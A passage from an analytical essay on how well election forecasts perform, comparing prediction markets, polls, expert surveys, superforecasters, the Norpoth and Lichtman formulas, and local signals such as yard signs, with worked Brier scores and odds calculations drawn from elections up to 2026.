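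Fees and the trouble of moving money between exchanges could explain many of these gaps, and a price can be a few cents off and still be a useful forecast. But the reversals matter to anyone reading the news, because a 3-point jump in a candidate's price on only one exchange most likely reflects something about that exchange rather than the race. Clinton and Huang also found that busier markets weren't more accurate once they accounted for the type of event, which fits poorly with Crane and Strumpf's account of the House districts. More trading probably improves accuracy only when some of the traders are well informed.

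### Brazil, October 2026

After Flávio Bolsonaro narrowly led the first round, his price on Polymarket rose from about 64 percent to around 80. Lula's chance fell to 13.5 percent straight after the first round, according to *Lula's upset not indicative of prediction market flaws, experts say* (Rybaltowski, 2026). Three weeks later, on the day before the runoff, Bolsonaro's price was 83 percent, up from 76.7 percent on the Friday (The Rio Times, *Brazil Bettors Back Flávio Bolsonaro at 83%*, 2026). It was 81 percent on the morning of the vote (Landymore, *"Prediction" Markets Were Comically Wrong About the Brazilian Election*, 2026).

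The polls were very different. A Datafolha survey published on 22 October had the candidates tied, and one from BTG Pactual/Nexus the day before the vote had Bolsonaro ahead by 50.5% to 49.5%. Lula won by 51.8% to 48.2%.

A reader could have checked the price against the polls beforehand by working out what polling error it assumed. With a standard deviation of 5 points for the error in the lead, a candidate needs an expected lead of about 4.4 points to have an 81 percent chance. Since the polls showed a lead of between 0 and 1, the traders must have thought that they understated Bolsonaro by about 4 points. In symbols, with Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution (NORM.S.INV in a spreadsheet):

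lead implied by the price = Φ⁻¹(price) × standard deviation

The traders had some reason to expect the polls to understate Bolsonaro. Brazilian observers were used to seeing the Bolsonaro family beat its polls. The first-round leader had also won every presidential runoff since Brazil returned to direct elections in 1989. But each of those leaders had won the first round by at least 5 points, and Bolsonaro led by about 2. Someone who expected the polls to understate him by 2 points, and thought the race otherwise tied, should have given him about a 66 percent chance of winning.

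Some professional traders apparently thought Lula had a better chance than the market price implied. In EconoTimes' *FhantomBets Said Professional Traders Rated Lula's Runoff Chance at 30% to 40%* (2026), a Polymarket trader blames the price on small-time bettors and says professionals gave Lula roughly a one in three chance. This is one trader's account, given after the result, and it raises the question of why the professionals didn't buy until the price matched their estimate.

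Risk is part of the reason professional traders don't correct the price. A trader who puts Lula's chance at 35 percent and can buy at 19 cents has an excellent bet, but expects to lose it about two times in three. The Kelly criterion, a common rule for making money grow as fast as possible over many bets, sets the stake at (belief − price)/(1 − price), here 0.16/0.81, or about 20 percent of the trader's funds. If the professionals have less money than the enthusiasts, betting a fifth of it won't raise Lula's price to 35 cents.

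The market was also small. Polymarket's trading between the two rounds came to under $32 million, out of about $249 million for the whole election, according to Zhang's *1300亿美元财富一日蒸发* ("$130 billion of wealth gone in a day"), a Chinese report on a column by Bloomberg's Jonathan Levin. The 2024 American presidential market had reached $3.7 billion. Brazilian shares gained about $130 billion in the weeks before the vote and lost it when trading reopened. Levin was less surprised by the odds than by investors who used them to price shares even though they could see the polls.

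### Did Brazil's ban cause the miss?

Brazil's finance ministry ordered Polymarket and Kalshi blocked in April. Lula then signed a wider ban on online betting nine days before the first round, the Associated Press reported in Savarese (2026), *Brazil's Lula promotes popular betting ban within days of tight election*. Levin argues that the people who moved the odds before the runoff were therefore almost all outside Brazil, many of them Americans from the cryptocurrency world. They would know little about the working-class suburban voters whom Rybaltowski credits with Lula's victory.

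The ban may have kept some Brazilians out, but it did not block access completely. In July, Martinez (2026), in *Brazil Banned Prediction Markets. They Keep Growing Anyway*, described the platforms as still growing there. Tupikova (2026), in *Brazil's Attorney General Weighs Action Against Polymarket Over Election Markets*, reported that Polymarket's markets on the election were still reachable five months after the order. But they could be reachable without being widely used, and a large Brazilian investor might well obey a ban that a student ignores.

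Other elections are a better test of whether odds are more accurate when locals can bet. Many British people bet on the Brexit referendum, which was legal and easy to do, but the odds were about as wrong as they were in Brazil. In 2024, Polymarket officially excluded Americans, yet its price for the American election was better than the models' forecasts. Locals can share everyone else's mistaken expectations, and outsiders can read polls. Brazilian share prices also suggest that local participation doesn't ensure accuracy, because many Brazilians trade shares, but this evidence is weaker if investors were copying the odds.

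The ban may have made the market thinner and slower to correct itself, but it doesn't seem enough to explain the 30-point gap between the price and the polls. Testing this would require records of who traded from where, like those Kalshi gave Crane and Strumpf, and nobody has published such records for Brazil.

### Serbia, and the reply that 20 percent chances do come in

In Serbia, the market gave President Vučić's list about a 70 percent chance of winning, but the Student List won by more than 13 points. A margin that large would normally be detectable before the vote, and half of the polls did favour the Student List, while others had Vučić's list ahead. In both countries, traders favoured the right-wing contender and were more confident than the polls as a whole.

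Defenders of the markets answered that unlikely things happen. The Irish Times' *Lula's shock election victory in Brazil does not prove betting markets failed* (2026) makes the point in its title, and even Landymore, who mocks the markets, concedes that a dry day doesn't discredit a forecast of an 80 percent chance of rain. They are right that one upset doesn't prove the prices wrong, and the trading records in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* suggest that political favourites lose slightly less often than their prices imply.

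But that reply works equally well for any forecast short of 100 percent, so it doesn't show whether 81 percent was a good forecast. Comparing the market's prices with even odds is more informative. Lula's victory was 2.6 times as probable at 50 percent, which the polls supported, as at the market's 19 percent. The Student List's victory was about 1.7 times as probable at 50 percent as at the market's 30 percent. If the two results were independent, they were together about 4.4 times as probable under even odds as under the market's prices. That is moderate evidence against the markets, though slightly weaker than it seems, because people write about the elections in which markets fail. A full count would need to include every election that year in which traders and polls disagreed.

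The markets' forecasts did improve quickly once there were votes to count. At 7:20 on the evening of the runoff, with Lula ahead by only 50.4 percent to 49.6, both Polymarket and Kalshi gave him a 91 percent chance, as Mendoza (2026) reported in *Bettors Back Lula at 91%, Expect Close Finish*. Traders who know which regions report late can estimate the final result from a partial count faster than most newsrooms. This makes a market worth watching on election night, even if its prices were a poor guide that morning.

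### Markets, models and race raters in the 2026 midterms

Nine days after Brazil's election, the markets did well. They gave the Democrats a 76 percent chance of winning the Senate, for a Brier score of 0.06, where lower is better. The Economist's 50 percent scored 0.25, and Silver Bulletin's 82 percent scored 0.03. If the Republicans had kept the Senate, the order would have reversed, with 0.25 for The Economist, 0.58 for the markets and 0.67 for Silver Bulletin. The polls had understated the Democrats almost everywhere, so the forecaster that gave them the highest chance was bound to score best.

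FiftyPlusOne, a forecasting site run by Morris, ranked itself first among forecasters of the House. The calculation may be sound, but a site that ranks itself against others must choose which races to include, which date to take the forecasts from and how to score them. Each choice can look reasonable and still change the order when the forecasters are close.

Scores for race raters such as the Cook Political Report are especially sensitive to these choices, because the raters publish words instead of probabilities. A scorer can treat "toss-up" as 50 percent, which scores 0.25 whoever wins, but "leans Democratic" has no obvious equivalent. Suppose a rater puts ten races in that category and the Democrats win nine. The rater's average score is 0.18 if the scorer reads the label as 60 percent, and 0.10 if the scorer reads it as 80 percent. That difference is larger than many gaps between models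 and markets. Scorers can avoid the problem by using each label's historical success rate, provided they set the rate before the vote.

Prediction markets have also done worse on congressional races than on presidential ones. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* reports that in 2022, FiveThirtyEight's model was more accurate, by a log-odds score, than Polymarket, PredictIt and two other market sources. The result was the same for House districts in 2024. By August 2026, traders had bet $133 million on the midterms, more than in the entire 2024 congressional cycle, but the money was spread over 7,466 markets. On Polymarket, 1 percent of the accounts controlled 68 percent of the betting, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

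Markets on such races should gain on models mainly as the vote approaches, when most of the money arrives. In the 2024 congressional races, only 8 percent of the money had come in by August. On Kalshi's election markets that year, 63 percent of the trading took place in the last five days. A trader who spots a mispriced House district in July has to lock up money for four months, and a bet of a few thousand dollars may push the price against her before she has finished buying. In the last week, she can find someone to trade with and gets her money back within days.

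In July, models have an advantage over markets because they can apply the same history of fading leads and polling errors to every district without extra work. By November, that advantage has shrunk, because the polls need less adjustment and traders can read the models' forecasts and add whatever else they know. The Iowa study found a different pattern, with markets doing best more than 100 days before the election, but it compared them with raw polls, which are least accurate early on.

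## Weighing experts, trained forecasters and prediction formulas

Other people besides traders add their own judgement to the polls. Before an election, journalists call political scientists, companies sell forecasts by people with good track records, and a few academics publish formulas. The political scientists know a lot about politics, the forecasters have a measured skill at prediction, and the formulas apply a fixed rule to every election, though people call all three expertise. A professor may know every marginal seat in Britain without ever having checked how often her predictions come true, while a retired engineer with an excellent forecasting record may know little about the candidates.

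### Tetlock's study of experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from political experts and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The 284 experts made about 80,000 forecasts, mostly by assigning probabilities to three possible outcomes, such as whether something would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average, they did slightly worse than someone who gave each outcome an equal chance. They were hardly better at forecasting within their own subjects than outside them.

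The critic Louis Menand concluded in a review that knowing a little can make someone a more reliable forecaster, but knowing a lot can make them less reliable. The Bruges Group, a Eurosceptic campaign, quoted this conclusion to argue against the Treasury's Brexit forecasts. Tetlock also found that forecasters he called "foxes" did better than those he called "hedgehogs". Mondaq's *How to be a better forecaster* describes hedgehogs as trusting one or two big theories, and foxes as doubting such theories, forecasting cautiously and changing their minds quickly.

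Tetlock's questions covered wars, economies and governments worldwide, often years ahead. Elections should be easier for experts to predict, because they have a known date and a clear result, and researchers have studied how polls behave for decades.

### What experts add to a polling average

In *Predicting elections*, Graefe (2018) compared 452 expert forecasts of the popular vote in the American presidential elections of 2004 to 2016 with the RealClearPolitics polling average on the same day. The forecasts came from 36 people, nearly all political scientists, whom the PollyVote project had surveyed repeatedly during each campaign. In 62 percent of cases, the expert's forecast differed from the polls in the right direction, being higher when the polls underestimated the Democratic share and lower when they overestimated it. Yet the typical expert's error was 7 percent larger than the polling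 average's.

Both can be true because an expert can adjust the polls in the right direction and still go too far. Suppose the polls give the Democrat 52 percent and the result is 51. An expert who predicts 51.5 improves on the polls, but one who predicts 49.5 misses by 1.5 points, which is more than the polls' error of 1 point.

| Expert's forecast, compared with that day's polls | Number | Share |
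|---|---|---|
| Right direction, and closer to the result | 196 | 44% |
| Right direction, but overshot and ended further away | 81 | 18% |
| Wrong direction | 173 | 38% |

56 percent of the expert forecasts were worse than the polls, but the average errors were very close, at 1.6 points of vote share for the experts and 1.5 for the polls. Graefe finds that averaging expert forecasts with polls helps, and helps more when the average also includes fundamentals. He doesn't conclude that anyone should ignore experts.

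The 62 percent is weaker evidence of insight than it looks, because the 450 comparisons cover only four elections. In all four, the experts' average error was in the same direction as the polls'. It was larger than the polls' in three and smaller only in 2008. The experts were probably good at recognising temporary swings, which they expected to fade, but bad at recognising the error that lasted until election day. The polls were a slightly better guide to the 2016 upset, overstating Clinton's share by 1.5 points over the campaign, while the typical expert overstated it by 1.7.

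Experts also look mediocre over a longer period. *The 2016 PollyVote Popular Vote Forecast* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2016) ranks PollyVote's component methods by their accuracy from 1992 to 2012. Experts were less accurate than expectation questions, prediction markets and index models, which count the factors for and against a candidate.

### British experts before three upsets

The Political Studies Association, the professional body for British academics who study politics, surveyed experts before the 2015 and 2017 elections and the Brexit referendum. It also invited journalists and pollsters to take part.

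| Vote | When the experts answered | Replies | Typical forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain 2015 | 4–21 February | 537 | No majority: Conservatives 278 seats, Labour 282 | Conservatives 331, a majority |
| Brexit 2016 | 24 May–2 June | 596 | Remain by 55% to 45% | Leave by 51.9% to 48.1% |
| Britain 2017 | 16–26 May | 335 | Conservative majority of 110 | Conservatives 317, no majority |

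The Brexit survey is the most informative because it asked the same people for a winner, a probability and a vote share. *Expert Predictions of the 2016 EU referendum* (Jennings and Fisher, 2016) reports that 87 percent thought Remain more likely to win, 5 percent thought Leave more likely, and the rest thought the two equally likely. Among the 33 journalists, 97 percent expected Remain, 10 points more than among the 496 academics. None of the 13 pollsters expected Leave.

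But when the survey asked for the chance of a Leave vote, the average answer was 38 percent. Academics gave 38, pollsters 33 and journalists 32, though only the gap between academics and journalists came close to statistical significance. If every expert had said 38 percent, all of them would have named Remain as the likelier winner, and a headline calling them unanimous would have left out how unsure they were.

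Treated as a probability, 38 percent gets a Brier score of 0.38, the best of any Brexit forecast in this comparison. Betting markets were at 26 percent or lower during the same days, for a score of about 0.55. Jennings and Fisher wondered whether the experts had learnt more from 2015 than the gamblers had.

Perhaps they had, but their answers are inconsistent. On average the experts also expected Remain to win by 10 points. If the error in that lead had a standard deviation of 5 points, Leave would have had about a 2 percent chance, and even a standard deviation of 10 points gives only 16 percent. A 38 percent chance requires a standard deviation of about 33 points, which is implausibly large. It seems more likely that many respondents felt sure of Remain and then hedged when asked for a number. They were right to hedge, but that doesn't mean they saw Leave's strength.

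The 2017 survey of experts came too early for a fair comparison with final forecasts. About 80 percent of the replies arrived on 16 May, more than three weeks before the vote and before the Conservative manifesto and most of Labour's recovery in the polls. *Expert Predictions of the 2017 General Election* (Fisher, Hanretty and Jennings, 2017) therefore compares the replies with other sources from that week. The polls had the Conservatives 17 points ahead, and the experts, on average, expected a lead of 15. Hanretty's forecast model predicted 412 Conservative seats, while the experts' average was 371 and their median 380. The Conservatives won 317 seats, with a lead of about 2.5 points.

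The experts were slightly more accurate than both the polls and the model, as Graefe's American experts sometimes were. But only 8 percent of them expected the Conservatives to lose their majority. There were too few journalists and pollsters that year to compare the groups, and the differences were small anyway.

Fisher and colleagues also asked people to rate their own forecasting ability, but those who put themselves in the top quarter were no more accurate. They expected slightly more Conservative seats than everyone else did, which was further from the truth, although the difference could easily be chance. About a fifth of respondents also had trouble with the probabilities, giving a Conservative majority of over 100 a better than even chance while forecasting fewer seats than such a majority needs.

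### What selecting forecasters adds

After his study of experts, Tetlock looked for people who could forecast well. His Good Judgment Project entered a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about world events. The organisers scored every answer and called the top 2 percent superforecasters.

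A forecaster could get into the top 2 percent by luck, but if accuracy were all luck, the correlation between a forecaster's accuracy in one year and in the next would be about zero. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a correlation of 0.65. At that level, someone who beats the average by two standard deviations one year should beat it by about 1.3 the next, so most of the advantage lasts. Teams of superforecasters also did 15 to 30 percent better than prediction markets on the same questions.

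No election pundit has a record like this, because there aren't enough elections. Selecting forecasters by their results on hundreds of questions avoids that problem if skill at forecasting other events, such as a ceasefire, carries over to elections. It probably does in part, since much of the skill is general. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) describes superforecasters breaking a question into parts and starting with how often similar things have happened, then adjusting for the details of the case.

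*Who will win the 2020 United States presidential election?* (2021), from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, shows superforecasters starting from past cases. In March 2020, one started with 43 presidents and removed those who had died in office, hadn't run again or had lost their party's nomination. Of the remaining 26, 16 had won re-election, or 61.5 percent. Leaving out the first three presidents, whose re-elections were never in doubt, made it 13 of 23, or about 57 percent. A month earlier, another comment had put the rate at 74 percent, counting only incumbents since Lincoln whose party had renominated them. Starting from past cases is a good habit, but the rate depends on which cases the forecaster chooses.

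### How the superforecasters did on elections

On the day of the Brexit referendum, the superforecasters, a group carefully selected over years, gave Leave a 24 percent chance. Western Independent's *Not so Superforecasting* (2016), a critical blog post, reports this figure. Its author had followed the forecasts on Twitter and says they never went much above 40 percent. Good Judgment also runs a public site that anyone can join. There, Good Judgment Open's *Will a majority of voters in Britain's upcoming referendum elect to remain* (2016) drew 1,740 people, whose combined forecast for Leave was 25 percent, one point higher than the superforecasters'.

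The best-documented figure for Trump in 2016 is the public one from Good Judgment Open (2016), where 4,493 people finished at 24 percent. It isn't a superforecasters' figure, although people sometimes quote it as one.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Public crowd | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave wins, 2016 | 24% | 25% | 0.58 and 0.56 |
| Trump wins, 2016 | – | 24% | 0.58 |
| Biden wins, 2020 | 78% (30 September) | 80% | 0.05 and 0.04 |
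| Trump wins, 2024 | – | 43% | 0.32 |

The superforecasters' 2020 figure comes from Good Judgment's *Biden has 78% chance of winning presidency, forecasters say*, and the crowd's from Good Judgment Open's *Who will win the 2020 United States presidential election?* (2020). The 2024 figure is the sum of the crowd's probabilities for two answers to Good Judgment Open's *How many electoral votes will Donald Trump win* (2024). Only 166 people answered that question, and they gave the correct range, more than 307 votes, a 10 percent chance. The main models and the markets gave Trump a better chance of winning than this crowd did. Good Judgment doesn't seem to have published superforecasters' figures for the upsets in Serbia and Brazil, so Brexit is the only upset here with a figure from superforecasters alone.

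If 24 and 25 percent were the right probabilities for Leave and Trump, and the two votes were independent, both would happen about 6 percent of the time. That would be embarrassing if someone had picked the two votes at random, but people talk about them because they were upsets. Tetlock gave a similar answer when the Financial Times asked whether Brexit made the superforecasters' earlier success on the Scottish referendum look like luck. He said that would be plausible if they had forecast only those two events, but they had a much longer record. His co-author, Gardner, points out in *Forecasting the Trumpocalypse* that a low chance isn't zero, as the markets' defenders did after Brazil's runoff.

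Both replies are fair defences of superforecasting in general, but they do little to show that superforecasters can warn of an upset that the polls and markets miss. So far, they haven't. The 2020 comments suggest why. Forecasters cited RealClearPolitics, the Economist's model, FiveThirtyEight's model, reports on voter registration and even Lichtman's keys, all of which anyone else could read. Training and selection make people better at weighing evidence, but even a careful reading of the polls will miss a group of voters that the polls missed.

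In Britain's EU referendum, the superforecasters seem to have been more confident of a Remain win than the polls justified. They gave Leave a 24 percent chance. If the error in the lead has a standard deviation of 5 points, that implies they expected Remain to win by about 3.5 points, but the final polls disagreed about who was ahead. Western Independent suspects that most of them were Americans who relied on London commentators and trusted the polls too little after the polling failure of 2015. This is a guess, but it is consistent with their forecast. The markets were even less accurate, giving Leave a chance of about 15 percent.

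The public crowd also misjudged how Trump was likely to win in 2016. In Good Judgment Open's *Will the winner of the popular vote in the US presidential election* (2016), it gave only a 4 percent chance that the popular vote and the Electoral College would go to different candidates. On another question it gave Trump a 24 percent chance of winning the presidency, so at least 20 of those 24 points were for him winning both. But the polls suggested that Clinton's lead was safer in the national vote than in the Electoral College, so Trump's easiest route was to win the Electoral College while losing the popular vote. The two questions had different participants, which may explain some of this. Still, the crowd seems to have reached a tolerable probability without thinking much about how the upset would happen.

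People who foresaw one upset were a little better at forecasting the next. Five days before the 2016 American election, Good Judgment Open compared its Brexit forecasters. The 215 who had thought Brexit at least somewhat likely gave Trump a 30 percent chance on average, and the others gave him 15 percent. Those forecasts earn Brier scores of 0.49 and 0.72, where lower is better. But even the first group expected Trump to lose. They may also have simply tended to rate populists' chances highly, which would have misled them in France the next spring, when Marine Le Pen lost the presidential runoff by a wide margin.

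A suggestion from Good Authority has the same problem. Its analysts thought forecasters should have looked abroad, and they name Duterte in the Philippines, Orbán in Hungary and Farage in Britain as signs that Trump's chances were better than the polls implied. They admit that choosing the right comparison is easier afterwards.

### Norpoth's primary model

One advantage of a fixed formula over a well-read forecaster is that it can't be swayed by what everyone else expects. Helmut Norpoth's primary model relies mainly on how well each party's nominee did in the early primaries, where American parties choose their candidates, and on how long the president's party has held the White House. Both are known by the spring of an election year. Time in office matters because voters often give a party a second term and then tire of it.

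By March 2016, Trump had won the New Hampshire primary, Clinton had lost it badly to Bernie Sanders, and the Democrats were seeking a third term. That month, when few people took Trump seriously, the model gave him an 87 percent chance of winning, with 52.5 percent of the two-party vote. He won the presidency, but with about 49 percent of that vote, more than 3 points below the forecast.

Four years later the same reasoning favoured Trump again, because he had won his primaries almost unopposed and his party had held the White House for only one term, while Biden had come fifth in New Hampshire. Norpoth (2020), in *Primary Model Predicts Trump Re-Election*, gave Trump a 91 percent chance of winning and predicted 362 electoral votes, but he lost with 232.

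In 2024 the formula again favoured the sitting president. Hungarian Conservative's *Primary Model Gives President Biden 75 Per Cent Chance for Victory* (2024) reported the forecast in the spring and noted that the model had been badly wrong in 2020. Biden withdrew in July, so the election didn't test the forecast.

Norpoth's Brier score for 2016 alone is 0.02, far better than anyone else's in the table of forecast models, but his average across 2016 and 2020 is 0.42. The Good Judgment Open crowd, which missed 2016 and got 2020 right, averages 0.31, and a coin toss would average 0.25. Two elections are too few to rank forecasters, but they show that switching to whichever method called the last upset can lead to a worse forecast in the next election.

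Norpoth wrote in 2020 that his model had picked the electoral-vote winner in 25 of the 27 elections from 1912 to 2016. He built the model in 1996, so it made only six of those predictions in advance. The other 21 elections had already happened, and anyone designing a formula will choose one that fits the known results. The 2016 version forecast the popular vote, which Trump lost. Norpoth switched to forecasting electoral votes for the 2020 version, on the grounds that they are all that matters.

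### Lichtman's thirteen keys

The historian Allan Lichtman is the most famous of those who correctly predicted the 2016 presidential election. He and Vladimir Keilis-Borok, a Russian seismologist who worked on predicting earthquakes, devised the "Keys to the White House" in 1981. The keys are 13 true-or-false statements. If six or more are false, the party in the White House is predicted to lose.

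- Four keys describe the incumbent party's position: it gained House seats compared with the previous midterms, it had no serious contest for the nomination, its candidate is the sitting president, and there is no significant third party.
- Two are economic: there is no recession during the campaign, and growth per person over the term has at least matched the average of the previous two terms.
- Five cover the administration's record: a major change in policy, no serious social unrest, no major scandal, no major failure abroad, and one major success abroad.
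- The last two require the incumbent party's candidate to be charismatic or a national hero, and the challenger not to be.

The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman is Famous for Correctly Predicting the 2016 Election* (2024) argues that only four of the 13 keys have fairly objective answers: the ones on House seats and the sitting president, and the two on the economy. Even the recession key depends on whether the public thinks there is a recession. Obama counted as charismatic in 2008 but not in 2012. When the count is close to six, one such judgement can decide the forecast.

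American University's *Presidential Predictions* explains that Lichtman attached two qualifications to his 2016 forecast of a Trump win, the first in his 30 years of using the keys. He had marked the third-party key false because the Libertarian Gary Johnson looked likely to get 5 percent, and a lower share could tip the count back towards the Democrats. He also warned that Trump was so unusual a candidate that he might lose anyway. Johnson got about 3 percent, but the forecast still held because Lichtman then counted Sanders's challenge to Clinton as a serious contest for the nomination, a key he had left undecided before the vote.

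The larger dispute is over what Lichtman was predicting. Before 2016, he had written more than once that the keys predict the popular vote, not the electoral vote. He therefore counted 2000 as a success, because he had forecast a win for Al Gore, who won more votes than George W. Bush but lost the presidency. PBS reported just after the 2016 election that Lichtman had predicted Trump would win both the popular vote and the election.

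| Election | Lichtman's forecast | Popular vote | Presidency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Gore | Gore | Bush |
| 2016 | Trump | Clinton | Trump |
| 2020 | Biden | Biden | Biden |
| 2024 | Harris | Trump | Trump |

A National Public Radio interviewer asked Lichtman about this the day after the 2016 vote. He answered that the keys and the "Donald Trump factor" had collided and produced roughly a tie in the popular vote, according to the transcript in WVTF's *American University Historian on Election Results* (2016). By 2020 he had a clearer explanation, which iMediaEthics' *Did Professor Allan Lichtman Correctly Predict the Winner of the 2016 Presidential* quotes. He said that Democrats now win 5 or 6 million surplus votes in New York and California, so he predicts only who will win, "which I did in 2016".

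The reasoning about surplus votes is sound, but the date when Lichtman changed his target is in dispute. The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman Says He Changed What the 13 Keys Predicted for 2016* quotes his 2016 text as saying that the keys predict the popular vote. Eigentaylor's *The Lichtman Perception Paradox* reports that the rule was still in the 2024 edition of his book. Lichtman rejects the account given by the Postrider's two writers, who build election models themselves and so are rivals of a sort. But they quote his own words, which are hard to reconcile with a change before the 2016 vote.

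In 2024 he forecast a win for Harris, and no choice of target can rescue that one.

### What a long streak shows

Until 2024, Lichtman's admirers could say that he had called ten presidential elections in a row, from 1984 to 2020. This is easier than guessing ten coin tosses correctly, which happens about once in 1,000 tries, because elections like 1984, which Reagan won by 18 points, are easy to predict.

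A better comparison is with an informed guesser. Of those ten elections, five had a popular-vote margin of more than 5 points (1984, 1988, 1992, 1996 and 2008) and five were closer. Suppose the guesser has a 95 percent chance of calling each of the first five correctly and a 65 percent chance for each of the closer ones. The chance of a perfect record is then 0.95⁵ × 0.65⁵, or about 9 percent. About nine in a hundred such guessers would call all ten, and a published forecaster with a perfect record might well be one of them.

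Lichtman was wrong in 2024, and also in 2016 if his keys predict the popular vote, or in 2000 if they predict who becomes president. Either way, he got 9 of 11 right. The informed guesser would average 8.7 and get at least 9 right 57 percent of the time. Even if Lichtman is credited with both 2000 and 2016, which gives him 10, the guesser would do as well about one time in four.

Lichtman deserves some credit for often making his forecasts long before the vote, when the outcome is harder to guess. According to The Postrider, he called the 1988 election for George H. W. Bush while Michael Dukakis was 16 points ahead in the polls. That correct forecast went against the evidence most people were using, unlike his 1996 pick of Bill Clinton, who had a similar lead.

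For upsets, however, the close elections matter most. Since 2000, six presidential elections have ended with a popular-vote margin under 5 points, and Lichtman named the next president in four of them. The leader in the final national polls also became president in four. Someone guessing by coin toss would have about a one-in-three chance of getting at least four of the six right.

There is little basis for choosing among the other academic formulas before an election. Of the Electoral College forecasts that a leading political science journal published for 2024, five favored Trump and three favored Harris. East Carolina University's *Dr. Lockerbie's 2024 Presidential Election Forecast* celebrates a model based on economic pessimism, which predicted that Harris would get 49.1 percent of the two-party vote. She got 49.19 percent. No such model can reliably come within a tenth of a point, so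 its accuracy was at least partly luck. With about a dozen formulas competing every four years, one will usually come very close, and its university will publicize the result.

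## Checking yard signs, canvass reports and other local signals

Norpoth and Lichtman used publicly available facts, but people who live in a contested area may know things that no formula or poll includes. A national poll of 1,000 people includes about 30 from Michigan. A union organiser in Flint can talk to more people than that in a week, including some who would never answer a pollster, and may notice that lifelong Democrats have stopped defending their party. The foreigners who reportedly set the odds in Brazil's runoff had no local contacts of this kind.

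But the organiser mostly meets union members in one city. In a neighbourhood that votes 80 to 20, almost every sign and conversation will favour the same candidate, whoever is winning the state. Surveys that ask people about their friends and neighbours have a similar weakness, but their answers come from many places.

### How far a signal should move a probability

Suppose the polls give an underdog a 20 percent chance, and then a friend reports that the underdog's yard signs are everywhere. How much the report should change that estimate depends on how much more common such reports are for underdogs who win than for underdogs who lose.

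Suppose the underdog wins 20 of 100 elections like this one, and the signs are everywhere before 12 of those 20 upsets (60 percent) and before 24 of the other 80 elections (30 percent). Widespread signs are then twice as likely before an upset. Someone who sees them is in one of 36 elections, 12 of which end in an upset, so the underdog's chance rises from 20 percent to 12/36, or 33 percent. If someone looks and the signs are not everywhere, the chance falls to 8/64, or 12.5 percent.

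The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the signal = odds before × (chance of the signal if the upset is coming ÷ its chance if not)

A 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4. Doubling them gives 2 to 4, which is again 33 percent.

| How many times likelier the signal is before an upset | A 20% chance becomes |
|---|---|
| 1 (no likelier) | 20% |
| 1.5 | 27% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 5 | 56% |

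Most anecdotes supply only the first half of the ratio, because few people know how often the same signs were up before the favourite won. The signal also has to add information that the polls lack. If polls already show Trump far ahead in rural Pennsylvania, a road lined with Trump signs there is expected, so the ratio is close to 1 even though the support is real.

### Yard signs and rally crowds

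A few researchers have counted signs and compared them with the vote. Maurice, Barclay and colleagues describe an early count in *Do Household Political Campaign Signs Help Win Vote Share?* (2023). In that count, from the 1978 race for governor of California, winning candidates had a larger share of the signs in eight parts of one city. For their own, much larger study, the researchers used Canadian Green parties' records of household signs delivered in 785 small polling areas between 2015 and 2019. Each extra sign per 100 registered voters was associated with a Green vote share 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points higher. In one district, the Greens averaged 13.2 percent where they had signs and 10.2 percent where they had none. In another, signs and votes had no clear relationship.

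Yard signs are some evidence of support, but some of the correlation has other causes. Campaigns deliver most signs while canvassing, so a street with many signs has usually had many visits. Signs may also win a few votes. Four randomised trials by Green and colleagues (2016) together suggest an effect of about 1.7 points.

The larger problem is that these studies compare places within a single election. They can show that the Greens are stronger on one street than on another, but a forecaster needs to know whether a party is stronger than the polls show. That requires repeating the same count before many elections, which nobody seems to have done.

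People who display yard signs are also a poor sample of voters. According to the political science blog Mischiefs of Faction, people are more likely to display a sign if they are ideologically extreme, religious or extroverted, and many do it to let others know where they stand. A quiet supporter in a block of flats won't appear in the count. An enthusiastic minority can therefore cover a county with signs for a candidate most voters there oppose.

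Rally attendance is better documented. The Crowd Counting Consortium, a project at Harvard and the University of Connecticut, estimates it from news reports and other observers' accounts, and disregards Trump's own figures. The Ash Center's *The Real Numbers* (2024) gives average attendance figures.

| Year | Average Trump crowd | Average Democratic crowd | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 5,000 | 65 (Biden, three rallies) | Biden |
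| 2024, to August | about 5,600 | about 13,400 (Harris, six rallies) | Trump |

The candidate with the larger crowds lost both times. Neither comparison is quite fair, because Biden kept his crowds tiny on purpose during the pandemic, as Roll Call's *It’s past time to retire covering rallies as signs of momentum* (2024) points out, and Harris had only just replaced him when the consortium published her figure. But a forecaster could always find a reason like that afterwards. To predict the result from crowd size, they would have needed to know beforehand which year's crowds to ignore.

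Crowds and signs have also suggested upsets that did not happen. Less than a month before the 2012 election, Politico reported that Mitt Romney's crowds were growing. Salon's *Donald Trump's size doesn't matter. Also, he's probably exaggerating it* (2015) cites that report as an example of misreading a rally. The Democratic Strategist (2022) recalls that hopeful Republicans also cited the number of Romney signs along the roads, and that Trump's supporters put even more weight on such displays in 2020. Romney and Trump both trailed in the polls and lost. Given this record, it seems best to treat signs and crowds as no more likely before an upset than before an ordinary result, and not to adjust the probability of an upset because of them.

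### Organisers, canvassers and local reporters

The best-known local warning of 2016 came from the filmmaker Michael Moore, who grew up near Flint. In his July essay *5 Reasons Why Trump Will Win*, he wrote that Trump would concentrate on Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Trump won all four states, which together had 64 electoral votes, the number Romney had fallen short by in 2012.

Moore did more than make a lucky guess at the winner. He published his essay months ahead and identified the route to victory, which the crowd on Good Judgment Open largely missed. But people remember the essay because it came true, and other predictions of his were wrong. In August 2012 he told Americans to practise saying "President Romney", and in October 2024 he wrote that Trump was "toast". He based the 2012 warning on Romney's money, not on anything he had heard in Michigan, so it may not count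 against his local knowledge. Even so, he has only one clear success, which isn't enough to tell how often such warnings are right.

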